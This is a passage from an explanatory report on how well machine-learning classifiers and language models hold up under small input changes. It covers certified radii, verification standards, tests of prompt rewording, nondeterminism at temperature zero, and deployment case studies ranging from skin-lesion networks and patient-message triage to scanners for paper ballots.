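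The developer cannot calculate p exactly and has to estimate a lower limit from samples. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies of an image get the same answer. With an accepted error probability of 0.001 instead of 5%, the calculation behind the rule of three gives:

p ≥ 0.001^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.993

R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.993) ≈ 0.5 × 2.46 ≈ 1.23

With 100,000 copies that all agree, the radius rises only to about 1.91, so large radii require very many copies. If 10 of the 1,000 copies disagree, the radius falls to just under 1.

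A certificate with a Euclidean radius of 1.23 does not cover every change allowed by the usual 8/255 rule. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a change of that size spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph moves each by only about 5.7/255. The certificate does cover some much larger changes to a few pixels.

In 2019, this was the only certified method that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the original classifier and chose the best noise level for each radius:

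| Euclidean radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image, which lowers clean accuracy. Newer versions therefore use an image-generating network to remove the noise before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) corrects for this network's errors. On handwritten digits, the correction raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses the trade-off by adjusting the amount of noise to each input. Its ImageNet system combines a denoiser of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million, so smoothing works on larger networks than any in the 2026 contest.

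The certificate applies only to the noisy vote, so the developer has to deploy the vote and not the original classifier. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Ordinary predictions are much faster because a small vote is usually enough. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the system abstain, even within the certified radius, by altering an input so that the vote is nearly tied. A company that used such a system would need staff to handle the cases it left unanswered.

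### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers proofs of this kind and the *formal methods* used to produce them, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. In the process it describes, the developer defines the network as an exact mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a formal method to check whether the network meets it. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

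The standard requires the developer to describe the *domain*, the set of inputs for which the network is intended, by clearly defined attributes. For a text classifier, one attribute could be the maximum length of a sentence. Anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs must also state a stability property. This can be framed as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the output varies by less than a threshold, or as a search for the largest domain on which the output is stable. The standard recommends, but does not require, that the training data represent the data expected in use.

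The standard distinguishes *local* properties from *global* ones. A local property concerns one test input and the inputs near it, for instance that a photograph of a car is still classified as a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A proof for one photograph does not extend to another. Certified accuracy is calculated from local proofs, so for new inputs it is an estimate subject to sampling error. If 520 of 1,000 complaints have a certificate, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all complaints runs from about 49% to 55%.

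A global property holds for every possible input. Such properties are possible in aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a physical meaning and an engineer can define its valid range. Nobody can define the valid inputs this way for images, because no simple rule determines which combinations of pixels form a picture of a car.

The standard also has sections on robustness during deployment and on monitoring changes in robustness during operation. These matter because a certificate applies to one fixed set of parameters. If the company retrains its complaint classifier, even on a few new complaints, it has to repeat all the proofs.

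### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A network that uses 32-bit numbers keeps about seven significant digits, and different processors may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. These errors hardly matter if the proved minimum score is +0.1, but if it is +0.0000001, the deployed network might still output a negative score for some allowed input.

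The contest organisers had to deal with this problem. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the altered input had to lie exactly within the allowed set. If the resulting output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool got its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise tools that had found a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network. PyRAT, which came third, can account for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. With other tools, a developer could require the lowest score to exceed a small positive margin instead of zero.

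Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. An early version of another tool, Agate, gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one, and they eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer who relies on a certificate should confirm it with a second verifier and also attack the certified cases, because a successful attack would show that the certificate is wrong.

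### Text and large language models

For text, trying every allowed change is sometimes enough. Suppose a complaint has 1,000 letters and the perturbation set allows up to two wrong letters. There are 25,000 versions with one wrong letter and about 312 million with two. A simple model that classifies a million versions per second would check them all in just over five minutes, and the result would be as conclusive as a proof. A language model that classifies 100 per second would need 36 days for this one complaint.

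Rewordings are harder because nobody can list them all. For the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP, the developers used a sample of rewordings to define a region for the verifier to check. They started with two collections of questions, one of medical queries and one of people asking whether they are talking to a robot. For each question, they produced rewordings, used a language model to convert every version into 30 numbers, and computed the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The verifier then had to prove that a small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

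The winning tool proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found a counterexample in each of the other 662. Neither result applies directly to real sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not match any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The verifier also checks only the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers. The company in the invented example could use this method and truthfully say it had verified its classifier, but most of the system would remain unverified.

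Language models are difficult to verify because of their design as well as their size. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) explains that transformers, the type of network behind these models, repeatedly multiply and divide quantities that both depend on the altered input. If two numbers could each be anywhere from 9 to 11, their product could be from 81 to 121, so an uncertainty of 10% becomes about 20%. Bounds therefore loosen quickly over many layers. The transformers in the 2026 contest had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them further to make verification feasible. Even though the allowed change was 1/255 per pixel, an eighth of the usual radius, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems undecided.

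Research on larger models continued throughout 2026. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) presents work on tighter bounds for transformers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), from October, connects transformers to weighted automata, which are much simpler models that move between states. Its subtitle is "Towards the Verification of Large Language Models", and research is still working towards that goal. No current method can prove that a large language model gives the same verdict on every faithful rewording of a complaint.

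Weaker guarantees are more realistic. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning. Such changes can shift a model's internal signals in a consistent direction. Correcting for this shift without retraining recovered much of the lost performance and increased the share of examples that the researchers could certify. The certificates cover random changes but not a deliberate search for a wording that passes. Longer generated answers remain future work.

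## Testing language models on reworded and mistyped inputs

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model's answers will remain stable when its input is reworded, so developers have to test samples of altered text. They can't define a small change by how much of the text is altered, because a one-word edit can reverse the meaning and a complete rewrite can keep it. Instead, they usually specify kinds of change, such as typing errors, formatting or rewording, and have someone judge whether each altered text should still get the same answer.

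It also matters which part of the text changes. A *prompt* is everything the model receives, which in the invented company's system is the company's instructions plus the customer's complaint. The company can keep its instructions fixed, but it cannot control how customers write. Rewording the instructions shows how much the reported accuracy depends on their particular phrasing, while rewording the complaints shows how much a customer's verdict depends on how the complaint is written. Researchers often call both kinds of dependence "prompt sensitivity".

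Free-text outputs are harder to compare. If the company's model also drafted replies, two drafts could differ in every sentence and still both grant the refund, so comparing them word for word would not show whether the decision had changed. *Ask Again* (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity many times, and at most 0.062% of the pairs of answers to a question were identical.

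Similarity scores tolerate more variation in wording, but they can miss a contradiction. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports average similarities of 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1 when each model answered 15 questions about bird flu 30 times. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" might score just as high. Developers therefore often ask a person or a second model whether two answers agree, though either can make mistakes. It is simpler to have the system state its decision as a fixed label before it writes the reply.

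### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted an idea from software engineering, where developers test a program's behaviour one function at a time. Their method, CheckList, has three types of test, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes. For the complaint classifier, they might look like this:

- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple examples to check one skill. The classifier should flag an obvious contradiction such as "The parcel never arrived, and the lamp inside it was broken."
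- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as a typing error or a different customer name.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding a contradiction to a genuine complaint should make the classifier more likely to flag it.

Only the invariance test measures stability, which even a useless classifier can have, so the other two are still necessary.

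In one user study, the team responsible for a commercial model that detects opinions in text found new bugs with CheckList, even though they had already tested the model extensively. In another, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people who did not.

### Writing and screening rewordings

Today, language models write most of the rewordings in published tests. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used the following process:

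1. GPT-4.1-mini rewords a question, with a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone".
2. A filter removes versions that share 80% or more of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini checks whether both versions ask for the same information.
4. A smaller model checks whether each version implies the other.

Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic screening in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the set of questions.

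*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser criterion. It accepts a change if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to find it. A language model checked samples of every type of change, and three experts checked the types most likely to damage the meaning. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

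Questions reworded by a model may also be too easy. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model tends to standardise the language, which could make a question easier to answer. The company should therefore include some real customer messages, with their mistakes left in.

### Repeating the prompt before rewording it

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a changed answer after rewording does not prove that the wording caused the change. The developer can separate the two effects as follows:

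1. Write and screen the rewordings, and fix the list before running the model on it.
2. Run every original prompt twice to measure ordinary run-to-run variation.
3. Run the reworded prompts in the same period, mixed in with the originals.
4. Compare the share of answers that change on rewording with the share that change on repetition.

In the earlier invented test, one rewording changed the language model's verdict on 90 of 1,000 complaints, or 9%. If the company ran the original complaints again and 40 verdicts changed, or 4%, the difference would be five percentage points. The uncertainty in that difference depends on how many complaints had changed verdicts in both tests. If none did, the earlier formula for paired results gives a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% interval of 2.8 to 7.2 points. Any overlap would make the interval narrower.

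The company can conclude that these rewordings change verdicts more often than repetition does. It cannot attribute all 90 changes to the wording, because some of those verdicts would probably have changed anyway, and it cannot tell which ones. The comparison also does not show whether the new verdicts are worse, because it does not use the correct labels. If repetition had also changed 9% of the verdicts, the company would have no evidence that wording matters, but its customers would still get unstable verdicts.

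Subtracting the repetition rate can also hide a real effect. Suppose the model answers "false" to one borderline complaint half the time, but always answers "false" to the reworded version. Two runs of the original disagree half the time, and so do one run of the original and one of the reworded version. The difference is zero, even though rewording changed how often the model answers "false".

Running each reworded prompt twice as well solves this problem. If the model answers "false" with probability p for the original and q for the rewording, then

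disagreement between wordings − average disagreement within a wording = (p − q)²

In the borderline case, answers to the two wordings disagree 50% of the time. Two answers to the same wording disagree 50% of the time for the original and 0% for the rewording, an average of 25%. Subtracting this average from the disagreement between wordings leaves 25%, which matches (0.5 − 1)².

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) sent each item to a model four times, twice in each of two wordings. They do not interpret results from models that give the same answer to the same wording less than 90% of the time. In a discarded pilot, a wrong setting reduced this agreement to 86%, which was enough to hide the whole effect of rewording.

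The timing of the runs also matters. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 would reject 30 flawed engineering problems. The model rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs in late September, but only 12 in a later run with the same prompts. The researchers could not tell whether the hosted model had changed or whether its normal variation was larger than the first three runs had shown. A company that had tested its original prompts in September and its reworded prompts later might have blamed the rewording for the drop.

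### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

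Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

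Part of the explanation is that rounding errors, which also complicate proofs, can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that kept only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101.

The order in which the software adds numbers can change because a server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*. The software uses whichever order is fastest for the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text may then differ.

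When the researchers forced the software to do its calculations in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. The invented company runs its model on its own servers, so it could make this change, but users of a hosted model usually cannot. Fixing the random seed does not guarantee identical answers, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, because the seed controls only the deliberate randomness in choosing tokens. Even if identical prompts give identical answers, a reworded prompt may give a different one.

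The variation differs between models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a maths contest had a standard deviation of 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the batch size. For a non-reasoning model of similar size, the standard deviation was at most about 2 points, probably because a small difference has more chances to grow over a long chain of reasoning.

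Newer models also differ in consistency. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports agreement across ten runs of identical prompts at a temperature of 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questionnaires tested. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other, so developers cannot assume that one model's figure applies to another.

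### Formatting and altered arithmetic, 2023–2024

Early studies found large effects. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spaces, and accuracy changed by up to 76 percentage points, according to Faghih and colleagues. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies from 2024. In one, Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million test cases, and found that rewording the prompt could change which model ranked higher. In the other, Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

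*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) altered school arithmetic problems, for example by adding an irrelevant clause, and also found large variation in accuracy. It changed numbers too, which changes the correct answer, so that part of the test measures whether a model can solve a similar problem, not whether its answer is stable.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies with much more capable ones, so the figures say little about current systems.

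### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid scoring. Some scoring programs accept an answer only in a fixed format. Others compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of checking a written answer. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have given the correct answer in another form.

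Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent across instructions, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On maths problems, where the scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the rankings were stable under both scoring methods.

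This is convincing evidence about average accuracy but much weaker evidence about single answers, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. People also checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. Only 73% of these questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 instructions, and on a set of difficult science questions only 52% did. The experiment had no repeated runs, so run-to-run variation may explain some of these changes.

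### Results from 2026

In March 2026, Romanou and colleagues published tests of open models and two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The table shows the largest percentage-point drop in accuracy within each group of changes, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added context | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
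| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaged words caused clear losses even in the commercial models, while rewording did little harm to any model except GPT-5. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step made it more accurate, but reduced its average loss under three of the most damaging word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

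These drops overstate the typical effect because each figure is the worst result in its group. Each test ran only once, so chance may explain part of some drops. The models had to answer with a letter, so the formatting failures that Hua and colleagues describe could have occurred here.

In April, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 models as judges of other texts, using 880 items. They avoided the problems of free text by permitting only a small set of answers, and they subtracted ordinary run-to-run variation from the results. They reworded only the instructions. This reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points when models rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, by 5.7 points when they judged whether a statement was true, and by 3 to 5 points when they compared two texts. After the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the first two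 losses clearly exceeded the two-point threshold they considered meaningful.

The coherence ratings also show why the repeated runs are necessary:

| Judge | Same rating on repetition | Same rating after rewording | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6% | 73.6% | 18.0 (12.8 to 23.6) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | 6.2 (2.2 to 10.2) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | 5.4 (−0.8 to 11.6) |

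Rewording reduced agreement least for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but mainly because its answers already differed so often when the same question was repeated. On the true-or-false questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer 99.0% of the time on repetition and 96.0% after rewording. A developer who uses a model to compare free-text answers is therefore better off with yes-or-no questions than with ratings. One weakness of the study is that nobody independently checked whether the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs meant the same thing, although the researchers printed all the wordings for readers to compare.

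In June, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gave the scoring argument some support. It scored each multiple-choice option in several phrasings instead of one, which narrowed the gaps between versions of the same test by 1.5 to 2.5 points on science questions and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on a test of everyday reasoning.

In July, Faghih and colleagues tested that argument more directly by giving 13 models reworded free-text questions from four benchmarks, each with 152 to 1,129 questions. On the two factual benchmarks, four language models graded the answers, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed. GPT-4.1, the newest commercial model, answered 76.3% of the questions about common misconceptions correctly in their original wording and 73.7% on average over all wordings. But for 21% of these questions, its grade changed with the wording.

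Rigid scoring cannot easily explain such changes, but the researchers ran each prompt only once. They relied on settings that should give the same answer every time, though hosted models do not guarantee this.

Faulty rewordings are another possible cause. On arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1's results varied with the wording for 15% of questions. People agreed with the automatic screening in about 92% of cases. Each question had about eight rewordings, so if the other 8% were faulty rewordings spread at random, about half of the questions would have at least one. Many of these faults would not change the answer, but they could account for much of the 15%. When GPT-5 also had to approve each rewording, the share of problems on which GPT-4.1's original result differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, but the stricter screening made little difference for the weakest models.

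Typing errors can still reduce accuracy more than careful rewording does. In August 2026, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reported that one kind of artificial typing error reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 arithmetic problems from 90% to 70%, even when the model reasoned step by step. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

Some tests find no effect from rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) asked models what they would deal with first, for example a dog or a painting left out in the rain. Two judges had to approve each rewording, and each model answered each approved version four times. Across 262 matched prompts, none of the four models showed a reliable change in how often it put the person or animal first. This is good evidence that the average choice was stable under those rewordings, although individual answers may still have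 changed.

Hua and colleagues are therefore probably right that rigid scoring exaggerated the large swings in average accuracy. But the results with repeated runs and fixed answers show that wording can change individual verdicts in newer models too, and how much it does so depends heavily on the task.

### Estimating performance over many prompts

A test with one version of the instructions cannot show how much accuracy depends on that version. Testing 100 versions on 1,000 complaints would take 100,000 runs of the model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduces PromptEval, which runs only some of these combinations. It uses the results to estimate how hard each input is and how well each version works, then predicts the missing results from these estimates.

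PromptEval can estimate the spread of accuracy over 100 versions with one to four times as many runs as testing a single version takes, so the company would need 1,000 to 4,000 runs. It would get estimates of the median accuracy and, for example, the accuracy that 95% of the versions exceed. The method relies on patterns shared between questions and instructions, so its predictions may be poor if one version fails only on a particular kind of complaint.

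Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, instead calculate how many versions a developer needs to test in full:

1. Choose a margin of error and a confidence level. They use one percentage point and 90%.
2. Define the permitted changes, such as different instructions, answer formats or worked examples.
3. Test a cheap reference model on many versions, for instance 100. Find the smallest random sample of versions whose average and variance are reliably close to those of the full set.
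4. Test every model on a sample of that size, and report the spread as well as the average.

They applied this to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The score ranges often overlapped, so someone could have picked a prompt that favoured a particular model. The number of versions needed varied with the benchmark and the model.

A rough formula for estimating the average shows what this costs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of s points between versions and the margin is m points, the developer needs about

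n ≈ (1.645 × s/m)²

versions for 90% confidence. With a margin of one point, that means 11 versions if s is 2 points and 68 if s is 5. For 1,000 complaints, the company would need 11,000 or 68,000 runs per model, plus 100,000 for a reference model tested on 100 versions. Lior and colleagues point out that a developer with a smaller budget can accept a wider margin or less confidence.

PromptEval reduces the number of test runs needed when every complaint is tested with the same set of instruction versions. This reduction does not carry over easily to reworded complaints, because each rewording belongs to only one complaint. To test customers' wording, the company would do better to use a few rewordings of many complaints and calculate standard errors clustered by complaint.

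The company will also use only one version of its instructions at a time, so its customers will not get the average accuracy over 100 versions. As with any other setting, it should choose the instructions on its development data and test that version once. It can then use the spread in accuracy across the 100 versions to judge how much a later edit could change the results.

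## The gap between reported accuracy and stability in deployed systems

Buyers mainly need to know how products already in use behave when their inputs change slightly. Published tests provide only part of this information, because most of them use research models that resemble products. The usefulness of each result to buyers therefore depends on how close the tested system was to one in real use.

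### Photographs of skin and mouths

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained networks to tell melanoma from harmless moles. On the usual measures, the networks did at least as well as dermatologists. The researchers then rotated and flipped the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. Depending on the test set, these changes led to a false alarm or a missed melanoma for 6.5% to 22% of lesions. In one set of 101 lesions, 16 were classified differently in different versions of the image.

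Clinics often photograph a lesion several times during a visit. Even when the photographs were unedited, the network gave conflicting verdicts for 24 of the 79 lesions with more than one photograph in that set.

The network's estimated probability of melanoma usually changed very little when an image changed, by a median of 0.014. But the network flagged any lesion with a probability above 0.209, so a small change was enough to alter the result for a lesion near that threshold. The training images included rotated, brightened and darkened copies, but these evidently did not make the network stable.

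These were research networks, not products. Young and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which zooming and other simple edits changed the output of another dermatologist-level network, though they did not test zoom themselves. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* also notes that such networks can be sensitive to shifting or rescaling an image.

In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested Moleanalyzer Pro, a product already on sale and approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 harmless moles before and after marking the skin with a surgical pen, as doctors often do before an operation. The software correctly cleared 84.1% of the unmarked moles but only 45.8% of the marked ones, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Cropping out the ink raised the share correctly cleared to 97.2%. Users who knew about the problem could therefore avoid it, but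 they could not have learned of it from the product's accuracy on unmarked moles.

Researchers now report such tests more often for their own models. *MultiDentNet*, a research system that screens photographs of the mouth, had these results for oral lesions:

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.7% | 0.995 |
| Lower resolution | 93.5% | 0.991 |
| Brightness raised by 20% | 87.9% | 0.947 |
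| Contrast raised by 20% | 83.6% | 0.957 |
| Random noise | 60.8% | 0.649 |

With higher contrast, accuracy fell by 12 points, although the model still ranked the lesions well. Many of those errors probably arose because the decision threshold no longer suited the scores, and a clinic could correct them by adjusting the threshold for its own camera. Noise made the ranking worse, so a new threshold would help much less.

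Some models are less fragile. *An explainable dual-modal diagnostic model for coronary artery disease* describes a research model that uses photographs of the tongue and face. Its AUC was 0.896 on unaltered images from an external test set and stayed between 0.893 and 0.900 after changes in brightness, contrast and noise. The noise was mild, and the brightness and contrast changes were at most 20% in either direction, so many of them were smaller than those used to test MultiDentNet. The AUC can also stay steady even when the model's verdicts on individual patients change.

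### Patient messages with typos and extra spaces

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They tested four language models, including GPT-4 and a specialised medical model, on 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. They also used one of the four, the small open model Llama-3-8B, to record whether every model's answers advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

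The researchers sampled each answer three times and compared the effect of an alteration with the variation between repeated answers to the original message. The table shows the results for advice to manage at home, in percentage points above that ordinary variation:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Care wrongly reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
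| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |

"Care wrongly reduced" means that the model now recommended staying at home when clinicians had judged that the patient needed more care. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so errors in the other direction must have fallen by a similar amount. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have missed the change, even though wrongly keeping a sick patient at home is usually the more dangerous mistake.

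In a separate test with 1,333 cases, the models had to name the disease, in some settings after a conversation with a simulated patient. Here accuracy did fall, by 6.5% to 7.5% with typing errors and by 6.7% to 9.1% with extra spaces.

The result for spaces is the most informative, because a space carries no medical information. A dramatic tone might reasonably affect a doctor's judgement of how much pain someone is in, although Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reports follow-up work in which changes of style or tone did not affect clinicians' decisions. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares clinicians and models directly and adds changes of format, but warns that some formats may hide or play down clinical information. A clinician who changes a decision after reading such a version may be right to do so.

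Gourabathina and colleagues note that the health-records company Epic used GPT-4, a commercial model, to help write to patients. They tested the model itself, but not Epic's product or any hospital's triage service. Llama-3-8B both changed the tone of the messages and classified the answers, so its mistakes may have affected both steps despite the researchers' manual checks. Newer models may do better, although typing errors also reduced the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on benchmarks.

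### Hiring tools and image detectors

In 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested Retorio, a commercial product that derived personality profiles from applicants' videos. The same person got a different profile when wearing glasses or sitting in front of a bookshelf. The test did not measure accuracy, because there was no agreed "correct" profile for the people in the videos.

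In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 general-purpose language models, many of them commercial, to choose between paired CVs for 70 occupations. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. The order should not affect the choice, and an employer who pasted applications into a chatbot would introduce this bias without noticing. Rozado did not test a specialised recruitment product, which might shuffle the candidates or score them separately.

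*Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) tested research systems that detect AI-generated pictures. Most did reasonably well on clean images, but several older designs lost much of their accuracy when the researchers compressed the pictures as JPEGs or added slight noise. Websites routinely compress uploaded pictures, so a detector has to withstand compression to be useful.

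### Invisible marks on paper ballots

Most US voters fill in bubbles on paper ballots, and a scanner decides which bubbles contain a mark. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied how such a scanner could be attacked if it used machine learning. They trained six classifiers and did not test any vendor's machine. In their scenario, an attacker who controls the printing of blank ballots adds a faint pattern to an empty bubble so that the scanner counts it as a vote.

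The researchers attacked 500 empty bubbles per classifier with a perturbation radius of 16/255, then printed the altered bubbles on an office laser printer and scanned them. They judged changes of this size to be imperceptible on paper.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary bubbles | Printed empty bubbles read correctly | The same after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 91.7% | 84.8% | 0% |
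| Small convolutional network | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 99.99% | 99.4% | 96.2% |
| Twins transformer | 100% | 100% | 84.4% |
| CaiT transformer | 99.95% | 100% | 13.6% |

Five of the six classifiers are almost perfectly accurate on ordinary bubbles, but their accuracy on attacked bubbles that were printed and scanned ranges from 13.6% to 100%. Before printing, the same attack reduced every classifier's accuracy to 0%. Printing and scanning destroyed much of the attack's pattern, but the attack didn't account for either step, so a better one might do more damage.

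The standard attacks at first seemed to fail. ResNet-20 still classified 64% of the digital images correctly when the attack could replace the entire image, a clear sign that the attack was faulty. The network's confidence was so close to 1 that the computer rounded it to exactly 1, which made the gradient zero. With a different loss, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% at a radius of only 4/255. Gradient masking can therefore arise by accident in a model with no defences.

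Even a weak attack could decide a close election. Suppose 45% of ballots are for one candidate, 43% are for the other and 12% are blank, and the pattern works on one ballot in ten. The trailing candidate gains 1.2 points from the blank ballots. On affected ballots for the leader, the scanner detects two votes and returns the ballot. If 30% of those voters submit it anyway, as Mahmood and colleagues assume, the leader loses 1.35 points and the trailing candidate wins. A classifier with a robust accuracy of 90% would therefore be inadequate in this election, although checking a sample of the paper ballots by hand could reveal the wrong result.

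### Equally accurate models that behave differently

A test set usually contains one version of each case, so the accuracy score does not depend on how the model would handle a rotated photograph or a retyped message. Ordinary training does not account for these changes either, unless the developer includes altered versions in the training data. Many models can therefore fit the data equally well but disagree on altered inputs.

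Suppose that false complaints in a company's records usually contradict the delivery log and are usually written in capitals. One model learns to detect the contradictions and another learns to detect the capitals. Both could score 94% on test complaints drawn from the same records, so the test could not distinguish them. But converting every complaint to lower case would ruin the second model's accuracy without affecting the first's.

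In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term *underspecification* to explain why models with similar test accuracy can behave differently once deployed. They trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test images was about 76%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy was about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They found similar differences in medical models, for example when they tested networks that detect eye disease on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

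A stability result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to the learning method or even the developer's training procedure. A company that retrains its classifier therefore has to repeat the stability tests, even if accuracy has not changed. Because stability varies between training runs, the company can also train several copies and choose the most stable of those that are about equally accurate.

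### Why tiny changes can do so much damage

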